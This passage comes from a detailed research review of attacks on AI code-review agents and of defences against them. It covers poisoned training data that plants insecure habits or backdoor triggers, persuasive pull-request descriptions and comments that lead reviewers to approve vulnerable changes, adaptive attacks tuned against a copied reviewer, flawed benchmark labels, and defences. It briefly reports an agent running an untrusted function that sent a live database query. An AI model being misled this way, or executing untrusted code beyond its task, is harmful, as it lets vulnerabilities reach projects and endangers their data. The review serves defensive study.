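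They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. One false claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. In multiple-choice questions, the model chose this claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the prompts. But when asked an open-ended question about what a wag is, it reverted to its earlier answers. Even with 5,000 poisoned ratings among 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time.

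The attack on code worked better. The researchers rewarded Python code that turned off certificate checking, which confirms that a program is connected to the right server. Afterwards, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of two-way choices, close to chance, but wrote the insecure setting in 60% of its answers to open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor a behavior it can already produce than to overturn a fact it has learned.

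The main obstacle seems to be the attacker's limited access. When the researchers wrote the poisoned training examples directly, the model repeated the target falsehoods in 93% of open answers. The result also depended on the training method. With direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, they report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open answers. They describe these effects as comparable, but 11% is far below 65%.

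Neither part of the study tested whether a model can be made to say false things about code. The wag claim is false but isn't about code, and turning off certificate checking makes code insecure but isn't a false claim about it. A more relevant test would reward answers that call the insecure setting safe, then ask the model directly whether it is. The wag results suggest that teaching this false claim would be harder than teaching the insecure habit.

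### Which attacks have happened outside laboratories

Contributors have got harmful changes past human reviewers on real projects. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite the XZ Utils backdoor and the "hypocrite commits" incident, in which a University of Minnesota team sent Linux kernel developers deliberately vulnerable patches, some of which passed review. Both cases show that a harmless-looking explanation can help get a harmful change accepted on a live project. Neither involved persuading an AI reviewer to restore an old vulnerability, which Melo and colleagues and Alexopoulos and colleagues tried only on isolated copies of projects.

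The poisoning results come from models that researchers trained themselves. The results show that such attacks can work, but not whether anyone has carried one out against a commercial assistant. The developer might not know about such an attack, because a backdoored model performs normally on ordinary code.

An outside attacker would also have trouble getting the poisoned samples into the training data, a step that most of the experiments skip. Wang and colleagues note that planting code in popular projects takes a lot of work and that nobody may ever collect the code. An attacker could instead publish an altered copy of a dataset, but developers rarely use datasets from unknown sources.

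### Wrong labels in the answer key

Researchers also use bug datasets to decide whether a model's answer was right, but the labels are often unreliable. Many datasets label a function vulnerable if a security repair changed it. But a repair to the customer lookup might also update the code that calls it, add a test and correct a nearby spelling mistake. Other datasets use different methods, each with its own errors. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes some labels based on static analysers and others based on a language model's confidence that a change repaired a vulnerability.

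In *VulValidate*, the largest check described here so far, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. For each one, an AI agent rebuilt the program as it was before and after the repair, tried to trigger the fault, and ran the same input on both versions. The label has good support if the fault appears only before the repair and the agent can trace it to the labelled function. Failing to trigger a fault proves little, because the agent may not have found the right input.

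The agent confirmed 57.2% of the labels and found 19.0% to be wrong. It reached no decision on 22.3%, and 1.5% could not be tested. If all its decisions were correct, the true share of vulnerable functions would be between 57% and 81%. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 581 cases without seeing the agent's decisions, and agreed with at least 90% of both its confirmations and its corrections. Agreement with labels that other people had assigned by hand was only fair to moderate, so the results may still contain many errors.

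Smaller manual audits found even less accurate labels. Zhang and Chen cite one in which researchers checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets. Only 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul were vulnerable.

Label errors affect both training and testing. When Zhang and Chen corrected the labels in BigVul and DiverseVul, all five detectors they tested scored worse, which suggests the detectors had partly learned to reproduce the mistakes. Retraining on the corrected labels improved four of the five on each dataset.

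"Safe" labels can be wrong too. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked alerts on repaired files and found that a quarter pointed to real bugs. For alerts from Claude Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5%. One of these alerts was about a program in the image software OpenJPEG that could write past the end of a block of memory, a bug the project later fixed.

This changes how Opus's false positive rate of 88% should be read. If 57.5% of all its alerts on repaired files were correct, and the files it didn't flag were sound, then its false positive rate on files that were really safe would be

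(0.88 × 0.425) / (1 − 0.88 × 0.575) = 0.374 / 0.494 ≈ 76%.

That figure is still high because removing the faulty files leaves fewer safe files in the denominator. It is also only an estimate because the sample had a different mix of vulnerabilities from the full set.

When researchers test whether an attack makes a model say false things about code, a wrong label can make a correct answer look like a successful attack. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 functions labelled vulnerable, of which only 750 are, and a reassuring code comment makes a model withdraw 300 of its warnings. Up to 250 of those warnings may have been false, so the comment may have made the model wrongly call as few as 50 vulnerable functions safe. The researcher can still establish that the comment changed 300 verdicts without relying on the labels.

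Newer datasets try to deal with labelling errors by rating how reliable each label is. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) describes one such dataset, VulSpot, which contains 503,332 functions. The paper says that errors remain and that the weakness types taken from the US National Vulnerability Database have not been checked. Gong and colleagues took a stricter approach by running an exploit on the approved code, so their result didn't depend on a dataset's label.

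## Measuring whether an attack caused a false claim

Researchers test whether an attacker's text caused a false claim by having a model review the same code with and without that text, then counting the samples on which its verdict changes. Most of the experiments on comments, framing and pull requests use some version of this paired design. They differ in what they compare, how they score replies and which samples they keep, and these differences explain much of the apparent disagreement between their results.

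### Counting changed verdicts

Suppose a model reviews 100 vulnerable functions, first without comments and then with a reassuring comment in each.

| | Detected with the comment | Missed with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Detected without the comment | 85 | 10 |
| Missed without the comment | 0 | 5 |

McNemar's exact test, which Thornton used, leaves out the 90 functions with the same verdict both times. For the other ten, it gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

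p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of changed verdicts, m is the smaller of the two counts, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If all ten changes go one way, m is 0 and p = 2 × 1 / 2¹⁰ = 2/1,024 ≈ 0.002. At least six one-way changes are needed for significance at the usual limit of 0.05, because five give p = 2/32 = 0.0625 and six give p = 2/64 ≈ 0.031.

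The direction of the changed verdicts matters more than their number. In the author-name tests by Shahriar and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 27 verdicts, 15 in one direction and 12 in the other (p-value about 0.70). GPT 5.2 changed its verdict on 28 functions, 23 in one direction and 5 in the other (p-value about 0.0009).

When every prompt covers the same files, a test meant for separate groups of files can miss a real effect. Alexopoulos and colleagues used such a test. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell by 6.9 points, or about 17 files, when the prompt included a claim that the code was safe, but the drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. McNemar's test, which accounts for the pairing, would have given a p-value of 2/2¹⁷ ≈ 0.000015 if no file had changed in the other direction, but the detection rates alone don't show how many did.

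A p-value is also a poor guide to the size of an effect. In one of Shahriar and colleagues' tests, a gap of 1.8 points was significant because the test used 970 Python samples. In Thornton's experiment, a four-point fall for Perplexity Sonar Pro was not significant because errors had left only 75 usable pairs.

### Effects that Thornton could have missed

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect an effect that exists. Thornton ran each combination once and defended this with a power calculation. The estimated power was over 99% for a ten-point effect and about 80% for a five-point effect, the latter with a looser significance limit of 0.10.

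Both figures are too high. Thornton calculated the p-value for the expected number of changes (ten or five in 100 samples), but the actual number varies by chance. If each sample has a 5% probability of becoming a new miss, four or fewer of the 100 will become new misses about 44% of the time. The table gives the binomial probability of getting enough changes, assuming that none go the other way.

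| True fall in detection | Chance of p below 0.05 (six or more changes) | Chance of p below 0.10 (five or more changes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 94% | 98% |
| 5 points | 38% | 56% |

The experiment could therefore easily detect a large effect in any one model, but would probably have missed a five-point effect.

Random changes in the other direction lower the power further. If 8% of samples became new misses and 3% became new detections, the net effect would still be five points, but the chance of a significant result would fall to about 22%. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's verdict changed on 29 samples, so a drop in detections would be significant only if at least 21 of those changes were new misses, a net fall of at least 13 points.

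Thornton treats five points as the smallest effect that matters in practice and says no model came near it. But Sonar Pro's observed fall was four points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a three-point rise to an eleven-point fall. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more reassuring because it newly missed one fault in 100, and a true five-point effect would produce one or fewer new misses only about 4% of the time.

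The results from the five commercial models are stronger evidence together than separately. If every model's detection rate had fallen by five percentage points, there would have been about 24 more new misses than new detections across the 473 comparisons, but the actual difference was one. The comparisons aren't independent, because the models reviewed the same samples, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 24 and one. Thornton's main conclusion holds up for the average commercial model, though a small effect in one particular model remains possible.

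### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword match | Replies that mention the expected fault | Whether the reply says the fault is present |
| Rejection rate | Changes that the agent declines to approve | The reason for declining |
| Share of rejections that name the security fault | Rejections with the right reason | Faults in the changes that the agent approved |
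| Attack success rate | Detected faults that the model misses after the attack | Verdicts that change the other way |

Keyword matching can hide a successful attack, because a reply that repeats the false assurance may still contain a keyword and so count as a detection. Thornton's audit measured how often this happened with the more elaborate comments but reports no rate for the adversarial ones, on which the main comparison depends. If 7 of Claude Opus 4.6's 94 counted detections with adversarial comments were repetitions of this kind, and the model had found all seven faults in the bare code, its new misses would rise from one to eight and p would fall from 1.0 to about 0.008. The audit also found the opposite error in one of 11 replies, where a model described the fault without using a listed keyword. That error can occur with or without comments, so it is less likely to distort the comparison.

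A rejection rate includes rejections made for unrelated reasons, such as a missing test or an untidy function name. Melo and colleagues also report the share of rejections that name the vulnerability, which avoids this problem but can mislead on its own. Suppose one agent rejects 90 of 100 malicious changes and names the vulnerability in 45 of those rejections, while another rejects 50 and also names it in 45. The second agent's share is 90% and the first's is only 50%, even though both identified the same number of vulnerabilities and the first let through 10 malicious changes compared with the second's 50.

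The attack success rate can also count random variation between runs as the effect of an attack. Shahriar and colleagues counted only faults that the model had detected under the neutral prompt, and measured how many it missed after the attack. They call this conservative because it leaves out faults that the model would have missed anyway. But a model whose answers vary from run to run will miss some of the faults it had detected on any second run, even without an attack. By this measure, Thornton's comments succeeded against DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in 12 of 53 cases (23%), even though the model's overall detection rate rose by five percentage points.

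Several open models in Shahriar and colleagues' simulated pipeline had attack success rates above 90%, which is far too high to be noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 16% is harder to interpret, because some detections may disappear without any attack. A second neutral review would show how many do.

None of the four measures records the false claim. An agent that approves the customer lookup without comment gets the same score as one that approves it and says "the query is parameterised", though only the second has said something false about the code. To count false claims caused by an attack, researchers have to check each statement in the reply against the code and see whether the agent makes the same statement when the attacker's text is absent.

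### Why a test needs safe code

A reviewer that flags every sample gives the same verdict with and without the attack, so both counts of changed verdicts in McNemar's test are zero and the reviewer looks perfectly resistant to the attack. Detecting this problem requires safe samples, because flagging those is an error.

Safe samples can also show whether an apparent improvement is real. Shahriar and colleagues define a utility index that subtracts the rise in false positives from the rise in detection:

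utility = (R − R₀) − (F − F₀)

R and F are the detection rate and false positive rate with the added context, and R₀ and F₀ are the neutral rates. They calculated the index only where the context raised detection, and took the higher value if both the reassuring and the alarming versions did so. The index was positive in 14 of 48 combinations of model, cue and wording, and its highest value was 3.56 points. When they repeated their experiments, the gaps between versions had an average standard deviation of 3.33 points, so even the largest of these improvements could be chance.

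Researchers should also report both the warnings an attack adds and those it removes on safe code. If a comment makes a model withdraw ten correct warnings and ten false ones, the model has become less likely to flag code, safe or not. If the model withdraws only the correct ones, the comment has misled it in a way that is much more useful to an attacker.

### How sample selection changes the results

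Melo and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano to filter their 2,250 malicious pull requests down to 1,062, which puts a ceiling on the scores of those two agents. At least one of them had approved each remaining pull request, so together they had approved at least 1,062 times out of 2,124. Their average rejection rate on the retained set, at the time of filtering, could not exceed 50% however capable they were. A fresh review would raise it somewhat, because some of the approvals were chance. Suppose one of the two rejected 40% of the retained pull requests. Adding back the 1,188 that both had rejected gives a rate for the full set of

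(1,188 + 0.40 × 1,062) / 2,250 ≈ 72%.

The other six agents also faced a harder set, but the filter didn't select for their own mistakes. The benchmark therefore exaggerates the gap between them and the two baseline agents.

The filter also made comparisons between description styles less reliable. In the full set, each of the 15 styles is paired with the same 150 code changes. Invented approvals and false bug fixes were among the styles that survived the filter most often, while claims of tidying survived much less often, so the styles no longer cover the same code. The remaining claims of tidying probably accompany mainly changes where the vulnerability is hard to see, which would make that style look more persuasive than it is. Scoring every style on the same changes would restore the pairing.

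### Repeat runs

Repeat runs show how much of a result is luck. Alexopoulos and colleagues reran the review of every approved malicious pull request five times. For the adaptive attacks, Claude Code approved the pull request again in 76% of reruns, and CodeRabbit did so in 66%. Each attack had ended at its first approval, so some of the pull requests had been approved by chance. The rerun rates therefore predict the outcome of another review better than the original success rates of 100% and 94% do.

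Ten reviews of one pull request provide less evidence than single reviews of ten different ones. Claude Code's 7 approvals in 160 repeated baseline reviews came from only two of the 16 pull requests. If every pull request had the same chance of approval, about six would have been approved at least once in ten reviews. An analysis that treated the 160 reviews as independent would therefore overstate its precision. Averaging the repeats for each pull request first is safer.

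Shahriar and colleagues repeated most of their tests three times on 180 vulnerable and 180 safe functions, and 37 of 42 gaps in detection had confidence intervals that excluded zero. Setting the models' randomness to zero reduced the average gap only from 19.7 to 18.5 points. Random variation clearly does not explain these large effects. Thornton's effects are small enough that repeating the tests would help settle whether they are due to chance.

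### Vulnerabilities that a model may remember

A paired design only partly deals with the risk that a model's training data included a published vulnerability and its repair. Any memorisation is the same in both conditions, so it won't create a difference by itself, but it can hide one. A model that has memorised a famous flaw may report it regardless of the comment, and so seem more resistant than it would be on unfamiliar code.

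In their framing tests, Alexopoulos and colleagues gave models each file's contents without its name or project, which makes it harder to recall a known CVE. They acknowledge that a model might still recognise the code, and one of their examples dates from 2012. An agent with access to web search or project history may also find the original fix during a review without understanding the flaw. That is a legitimate way for a deployed reviewer to catch an attack, but the result won't carry over to new vulnerabilities.

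The best remedy is to include flaws that became public after the model's training data ends and to report the results for them separately. Newly written samples like Thornton's also help, though a new function with a textbook SQL injection may still closely resemble thousands of training examples.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Differences between models can't fully explain why the studies' results differ, because some models were tested in more than one study. GPT-5.2's detection rate fell by about one point with Thornton's adversarial comments and by 21 points when Shahriar and colleagues mentioned the benefits of recognising safe code. Llama 3.3's detection rate fell by one point and 42 points, respectively.

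The two experiments differed in almost every other way. Thornton's samples were short and had one recognisable fault each, while Shahriar and colleagues used real functions that the models could barely tell from their repaired versions. Thornton asked for a list of vulnerabilities, and Shahriar and colleagues asked for a verdict with at most ten words of explanation. The misleading comments made claims about the code, whereas the misleading remark gave the model a reason to prefer a safe verdict.

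The choice of baseline explains another part of the disagreement. Shahriar and colleagues mainly compare detection rates under reassuring text with those under alarming text. Mistral's rates differed by 23.5 points between an eminent and a junior security author, and by 25.5 points between an experienced and a first-time contributor. Compared with neutral text, the reassuring label lowered detection by 17.5 points in the first case but only 10.3 in the second. The rest of each gap came from extra detections under the unflattering label, which an attacker has no reason to use. Averaged over the eight models, naming the security expert lowered detection of C and C++ faults by only 3.9 points from neutral. The study's results on authorship are therefore much closer to Thornton's finding about forged sign-offs than its headline figures suggest.

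The wording of the review prompt also matters. With the same adversarial comments, Thornton's commercial models newly missed 14 faults under the plain prompt, 4 under a prompt that warned against trusting comments, and 10 under one that prescribed a method of analysis. Melo and colleagues' prompt did not mention security, and their weaker agents often accepted claims they could not check. Thornton's models, which were told to look for vulnerabilities, mostly ignored such claims. No experiment has varied both the prompt and whether the claim could be checked, so it isn't clear which accounts for the difference.

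Fixed and adaptive attacks are also hard to compare because researchers count them differently. Alexopoulos and colleagues count fixed claims per attempt (1 success in 264) and adaptive attacks per vulnerability (32 successes in 33). An attacker who tries repeatedly will sometimes succeed by luck. To measure how often, the researchers took 17 cases that had needed revision and submitted ten new descriptions for each, written without feedback from the reviewer. The reviewer approved at least one description in 7 of the 17 cases, but none of the approved descriptions passed all five reruns. Extra attempts therefore explain some of the adaptive attacker's advantage, and feedback explains most of the rest.

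Gong and colleagues found much lower rates for revised descriptions, which is compatible with these results because they tested better-defended reviewers and defined success more strictly.

### A specification for a sound test

A test that avoided these problems would have the following features.

1. **Verified samples.** Each vulnerable sample has a working exploit, and each safe counterpart defeats it. Some of the flaws became public after the model's training data ends.
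2. **Three versions of the text.** The model sees the code with no added text, with neutral text of similar length, and with the attacker's text. The neutral version shows whether any added text would have had the same effect.
3. **Honest reassurance.** Some safe samples carry the same reassurance where it is true, such as a real approval or a gateway that does check permissions. These samples measure the cost of distrusting everyone.
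4. **A realistic prompt.** The review prompt comes from a real project and stays the same across conditions. A second prompt, with or without instructions about security, shows how far the result depends on it.
5. **No filtering by the models under test.** If cost requires a smaller set, the researchers choose it at random or use models that they will not score.
6. **Repeat runs in every condition.** The researchers average the repeats for each sample before comparing conditions.
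7. **Scoring by statement.** People who don't know which text the model saw mark the verdict, the reason and any other claim about the code as true or false. Omissions go in a separate count.
8. **Changes in both directions.** The results list new misses and new detections for vulnerable code, and new and withdrawn false alarms for safe code.
9. **A stated attacker.** Fixed and adaptive attacks have separate results, with the number of attempts allowed. A control group gets the same number of attempts without feedback, and a fresh review checks each success.
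10. **A sample size set in advance.** If chance alone changes 3% of verdicts in each direction, an 80% probability of detecting a five-point effect requires well over 300 vulnerable samples.

With 350 vulnerable and 350 safe samples, three versions of the text and five runs of each, the fixed part of the test would take 10,500 reviews per model. Thornton's study used 14,012 in total across eight models. That many reviews is affordable for short functions, but an agent that explores a whole repository costs far more per review, so tests of complete pull requests will probably be able to detect only larger effects.

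## Defences that discount untrusted text or check its claims

A project can protect its review agent from false reassurance by removing the author's text, telling the agent to distrust it, or checking its claims. Instruction ranking and spotlighting, described earlier, mainly stop models from following instructions in untrusted text, so they do little against false claims that contain no instructions. Removing all of the author's text has stopped persuasion most reliably in tests so far, but it also removes honest explanations. Checking claims keeps those explanations, but researchers have tested it much less.

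### Removing comments from the code

A simple program can strip the comments from a file before a model reads it. This didn't help overall when Thornton tried it. Detection averaged 93.2% across four commercial models, compared with 92.5% when adversarial comments were left in, and DeepSeek Chat's rate fell from 93% to 89%.

Thornton's conclusion that weaker models need the context that comments provide rests on weak evidence. Removing the comments turns every version of a sample into the same bare code, on which DeepSeek had already scored 89% in the main experiment. Its higher score with adversarial comments came from a net gain of four samples, which could easily be chance. A comment that denies a particular fault also mentions it, which may have helped DeepSeek notice it.

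*Cloudflare finds AI code review can be fooled*, a news summary of Cloudflare's experiments, advises removing comments where possible and replacing variable names with neutral ones. Removing comments at least shortens the input when a script is padded with thousands of lines of false notices.

### Warning the reviewer

A project can leave the text in place and tell the model not to trust it. Thornton's warning prompt told models to treat all comments as untrusted and judge only the code that runs. With adversarial comments, new misses fell from 14 to 4 under this prompt, but only to 10 under another that told models to trace data from where it enters the program to where the program uses it. Thornton suggests that this prescribed method made models less likely to notice unexpected faults.

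Shahriar and colleagues got worse results when they used warnings to defend against their combined attack. The attack added a famous author's name, a remark about avoiding delays and a list of passed checks to text that a contributor controls. The weaker warning told models in general terms to ignore such text. The stronger one named each kind of text and added that the person submitting the code might have written it. The table gives the share of previously detected faults that each model then missed.

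| Model | No warning | Weaker warning | Stronger warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 97% | 87% | 69% |
| Llama 4 | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93% | 83% | 49% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 89% | 87% | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 75% | 64% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 33% | 18% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 21% | 25% |

They conclude that warnings are insufficient, which is right for the open models. But the stronger warning prevented about 87% of Gemini's misses and 73% of GPT's, so it is worth adding for those two. Claude did worse with either warning, and the experiment doesn't show why.

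This result may differ from Thornton's partly because a warned model can check a false comment against the code, whereas the remark about delays contains nothing to disprove. Neither study measured how many extra false alarms the warnings caused on safe code.

### Removing descriptions and commit messages

The software can remove everything the attacker wrote except the code before the model reads the input. The verdict f(C₁, S) then becomes the neutral verdict f(C₀, S), and the reviewer makes only the mistakes it would have made without the attacker's other text.

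Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this on the 32 pull requests that had got past Claude Code or CodeRabbit in their adaptive attacks. They first removed the description and, if the agent still didn't reject the change, also removed the commit message and code comments. Later they removed the commit message and the comments separately to see which mattered. The table counts changes that the agent didn't clearly reject.

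| Text removed | Claude Code, of 17 | CodeRabbit, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |
| Baseline, with no persuasive text | 1 | 3 |

Removing the description alone restored detection in half of the 32 cases. Removing all three kinds of text restored it in all but four, where the agents had also approved the changes at baseline, without the persuasive text. For CodeRabbit, one attack still worked when only the comments were left, and a different one still worked when only the commit message was left. A project that removes only the description can therefore still be attacked through the comments or the commit message.

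The attackers in this test had prepared their text for a reviewer that would read it. An attacker who knew about the removal would focus on the code instead, and Gong and colleagues found that attacks through the code can work. Removal also has to cover documentation, linked bug reports and any instruction files in the same pull request.

### What a reviewer loses without the explanation

Alexopoulos and colleagues removed text only from malicious changes, so their results don't show how often the agents would reject honest changes that had no explanation. Some honest changes need an explanation, such as one that deletes a check because a gateway now performs it.

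The reviewer also loses evidence against the attacker, since false descriptions and bug reports helped expose some of the attacks described earlier. Without a description, a reviewer can't tell whether a change does what its author intended, which is much of the purpose of ordinary code review.

A project can limit these losses by reviewing each change twice, once with the author's text and once without, and keeping every warning from either review. Thornton tested a version of this for code comments. Apart from random variation, a false comment then can't remove a warning that the code alone would have produced.

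The price is a second review and more false alarms. If each review wrongly flags 10% of safe changes, the two together will flag between 10% and 20%. If their mistakes are independent, the figure is

1 − (1 − 0.10)² = 19%.

### Adding a static analyser's findings

The best result in Thornton's comparison came from running a static analyser first and putting its findings in the prompt. For example, the prompt might include a possible SQL injection on line 15 and an instruction to check whether it is real. This gives the model a specific problem to check instead of an open-ended search. Comment screening, the fourth defence, used about 30 text patterns to spot suspicious comments and added a warning to the prompt when it found one.

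| Defence | Detection rate, four models | DeepSeek Chat | Earlier misses recovered, of 57 | Other faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis findings | 96.9% | 96.6% | 27 | 6 |
| Double pass | 96.1% | 94.5% | 20 | 8 |
| Comment screening | 95.1% | 92.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Comment removal | 93.2% | 89.0% | 17 | 39 |

The last column follows from the other figures if each model reviewed about 290 versions of the samples under each defence. According to that column, comment removal didn't help because models caught 17 of the faults they had missed earlier but missed 39 faults outside that group.

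The 92.5% detection rate without a defence isn't a fair baseline for this table, because it covers only the adversarial comments on 100 samples. The defence tests seem to have also included Thornton's other misleading comments, some of them on 30 easier samples. Judging by the earlier results, three of the four models would have detected about 94% of the faults on that mix without any defence, so the static analysis findings probably improved detection by about three percentage points, not four.

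The zero for comment screening is also doubtful. With screening, the models missed 57 faults, the same number as before. If they recovered none of the earlier misses, they must have missed the same 57 faults both times, which is unlikely when answers vary between runs. Thornton may have counted recoveries against the screening run itself, which would make the score zero by definition.

The choice of samples is a larger problem because it favoured static analysis. Thornton had confirmed with conventional analysers that each of the 100 faults was detectable, so the prompt could contain the answer. In the bug report attacks by Przymus, Happe and Cito, by contrast, the static analyser CodeQL flagged none of the 51 patches. An empty result does not help the model find the fault and may make it more likely to judge the code safe.

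The scoring favoured this defence too. A model that called the reported SQL injection a false alarm could still be credited with detecting it, because its reply would contain the expected keyword. The experiment also had no safe samples, so it couldn't show whether models verified the findings or simply agreed with them.

Combining a language model with a static analyser may still be worthwhile. Thornton cites *SAST-Genius*, a 2025 system in which a language model filters a static analyser's warnings, and reports that it cut false alarms by 91%. But an attacker could try to persuade the model to dismiss real warnings, so a project under attack should show the maintainer the analyser's findings whatever the model concludes.

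Fixed rules can't be swayed by misleading text. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' adaptive attacks, all but one of the 33 vulnerabilities eventually got through. The exception involved a function that runs text as code, and CodeRabbit flagged the call in every round, whatever the description said. A fixed rule against such functions would also cause false alarms where a project uses them safely.

### Testing the author's claims one at a time

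Melo and colleagues propose that a review agent should identify what a pull request claims, then test each claim against the diff, the surrounding code, the tests, the project's history or independent outside evidence. They did not test the proposal, but some of their results support making it a fixed procedure, because an attacker can influence an agent's decision about when to check. GPT-5.4-nano checked the list of changed files about three times as often when the description listed many harmless edits as when it cited an invented expert assessment of the same code.

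A full procedure could work like this:

1. **Review the code without the author's text.** The agent lists its security concerns before anyone has offered a reason to dismiss them.
2. **Extract the claims.** The agent turns the description, commit messages and comments into separate statements, including implied ones. Calling a check "redundant" implies that another check exists.
3. **Match claims to concerns.** The agent asks which claims would resolve a concern if they were true. It can skip the rest.
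4. **Test each remaining claim.** The agent uses a source that the contributor could not have written, and records the claim as confirmed, contradicted or unverified.
5. **Report the result.** A concern stands unless confirmed claims resolve it.

Suppose a pull request deletes the permission check from the payments page. The description reads: "This removes a redundant check. All requests go through the gateway, which already checks permissions. The security team approved the change last week, and all tests pass."

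In step 1, the agent notes that the change deletes the only permission check it can see. In steps 2 to 4, it might find the following.

| Claim | Where the agent looks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All requests go through the gateway | Routing files on the main branch | Confirmed |
| The gateway checks permissions | Settings on another company's servers | Unverified |
| The security team approved the change | The platform's record of approvals | Contradicted: the team approved an earlier version that kept the check |
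| All tests pass | The platform's record of its own test run | Confirmed, but no test opens the page as an unauthorised user |

The agent should not approve this change, even though two of the four claims are true. It can report that the deletion is unsafe unless the gateway checks permissions for the payments page, that it couldn't confirm this check, and that the recorded approval doesn't cover the deletion. The maintainer then only has to ask the person who runs the gateway whether it checks those permissions. If it does, an honest contributor loses a little time but doesn't have to restore the old check.

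### Getting approvals and test results from the platform

A contributor can write "approved by the security team" or "all tests pass" in the description of a change even when it's false. The hosting platform keeps its own records of who approved the change and whether its tests passed, and the contributor can't alter those records by editing the description. The software around the agent should fetch them directly and label them as coming from the platform. If they appeared in the prompt next to the contributor's text without labels, the agent couldn't tell a real test result from a forged one.

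An approval also applies to a particular version of the code. A contributor could get a harmless version approved and then add the dangerous change, so the agent has to compare the approved version with the current one.

Test results need similar care because a pull request can change the tests. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker controls any tests, comments and documentation in a pull request they submit, and trust only the earlier version of the repository and the review system itself. A project following that rule would run its existing tests as well as the new ones, and would take the reviewer's guidance files from the main branch. Copilot instead takes them from the branch with the proposed change.

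The names on commits also need checking. Shahriar and colleagues cite research showing that 95.4% of users don't sign their commits, which would attach cryptographic proof of who made them. Without a signature, the name and email address on a commit are weak evidence of who made it.

### How checks can fail

A check can give the wrong answer if the attacker's text influences it. For example, a comment written by the attacker can satisfy a check that only searches for certain words, so an agent has to confirm that it has found code that runs.

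According to Checkmarx's *Bypassing Claude Code*, a test that the assistant writes itself may be unable to reveal the fault. If such a test finds nothing, the assistant should therefore record the claim as unverified.

Running tests can also be dangerous. Researchers at Checkmarx saw Claude Code run a badly named function during a review to find out what it did, and the function sent a live query to a database. The query was harmless, but a stranger's code might not be, so the agent needs an isolated machine without passwords or access to real data.

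The agent could also miss a claim or misjudge the evidence. As a safeguard, one model could extract the claims without the persuasive wording, and a second model could receive only those claims and the evidence. This should remove appeals to urgency and authority, but the second model would still have to catch any false claims.

### A reviewer that has to support its own claims

Chen and colleagues built and tested a related system, PRGuard, which checks the reviewer's claims instead of the author's. It names a specific suspected vulnerability, then checks each fact the suspicion depends on against the repository, retrieving more files if needed. To confirm the unauthorised access to saved runs described earlier, it would have to show that users control the run's ID, that the lookup ignores which project the run belongs to, and that the lookup should be limited to one project.

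PRGuard blocked about as many of the 31 malicious pull requests as CodeRabbit but identified about 22 of the real vulnerabilities, compared with CodeRabbit's 16. Its lead was largest on the 14 changes that lacked a necessary protection, where it identified what was missing in nine cases and CodeRabbit did so in three.

PRGuard's advantage over CodeRabbit may be smaller on new cases. On the 12 vulnerabilities that PRGuard had itself discovered, it blocked the change for the right reason and with supporting evidence in ten cases, compared with four for CodeRabbit. This six-case gap equals PRGuard's whole lead across all 31, although the two measures differ slightly. The comparison also doesn't show how well PRGuard resists a persuasive author.

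### Human reviewers and trusted contributors

People can find out things that a review agent can't, for example by asking the security team whether it approved a change. Attackers can also copy a project's automated reviewer and revise a pull request privately until the copy approves it, which they can't do with a human maintainer. Alexopoulos and colleagues didn't test their attacks on people, but they expect the generated descriptions would make a human reviewer suspicious.

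Human reviewers can be persuaded too. Melo and colleagues cite a case in which a reviewer's concern about leaking sensitive data led to no change after the developer called the behaviour a deliberate design choice. Linux reviewers also approved some of the "hypocrite commits" described earlier. Human review is therefore most useful when the reviewer gets a specific open question, such as the one about the gateway, rather than just another request to approve.

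A contributor's record is also relevant evidence. Someone who has maintained a project for years has more to lose than someone with a new account, so a project can reasonably require a second human approval when newcomers change sensitive files. But a signature proves only who controls the signing key. Signatures would not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor, and an attacker who takes over a trusted account inherits its reputation.

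### Defences against poisoned training data

None of the methods for handling a pull request's text repairs a model that has learned from poisoned data. Removing comments and descriptions would not help if the trigger is in the code, as in the experiments by Lee, Tsai and colleagues, where the trigger was a branch that never runs. The model itself also produces the false claim, so the pull request author's text may contain nothing to check.

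Developers can try to remove poisoned samples before training. One method, called spectral signatures, looks for samples that a model represents in an unusual way. Each training sample i produces a list of numbers rᵢ inside the model. The defender subtracts the average r̄ over all the samples, finds the direction v in which the samples vary most, and gives each one a score:

scoreᵢ = [(rᵢ − r̄) · v]²

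Samples that share a trigger may stand out in the same direction in the model's representation and get high scores. The defender removes the highest scorers and retrains the model. This can fail if the trigger affects the representation only weakly, or if ordinary differences between samples are larger than its effect. It can also remove useful data. The defender can instead scan the training files for insecure code, though attacks like CodeBreaker can evade the scan.

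A project that uses a commercial assistant can't inspect the training data, so it has to rely on checks that don't depend on the same model. A static analyser's rules don't come from poisoned training samples, and a working exploit proves that a fault exists regardless of the model's output. A second model helps only if its developer didn't train it on the same poisoned data.

Shahriar and colleagues suggest training models to give the same verdict on code whatever context comes with it. This would protect against persuasive descriptions but not backdoors, and a model that learned to do it perfectly would ignore true explanations as well as false ones.

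### What vendors advise

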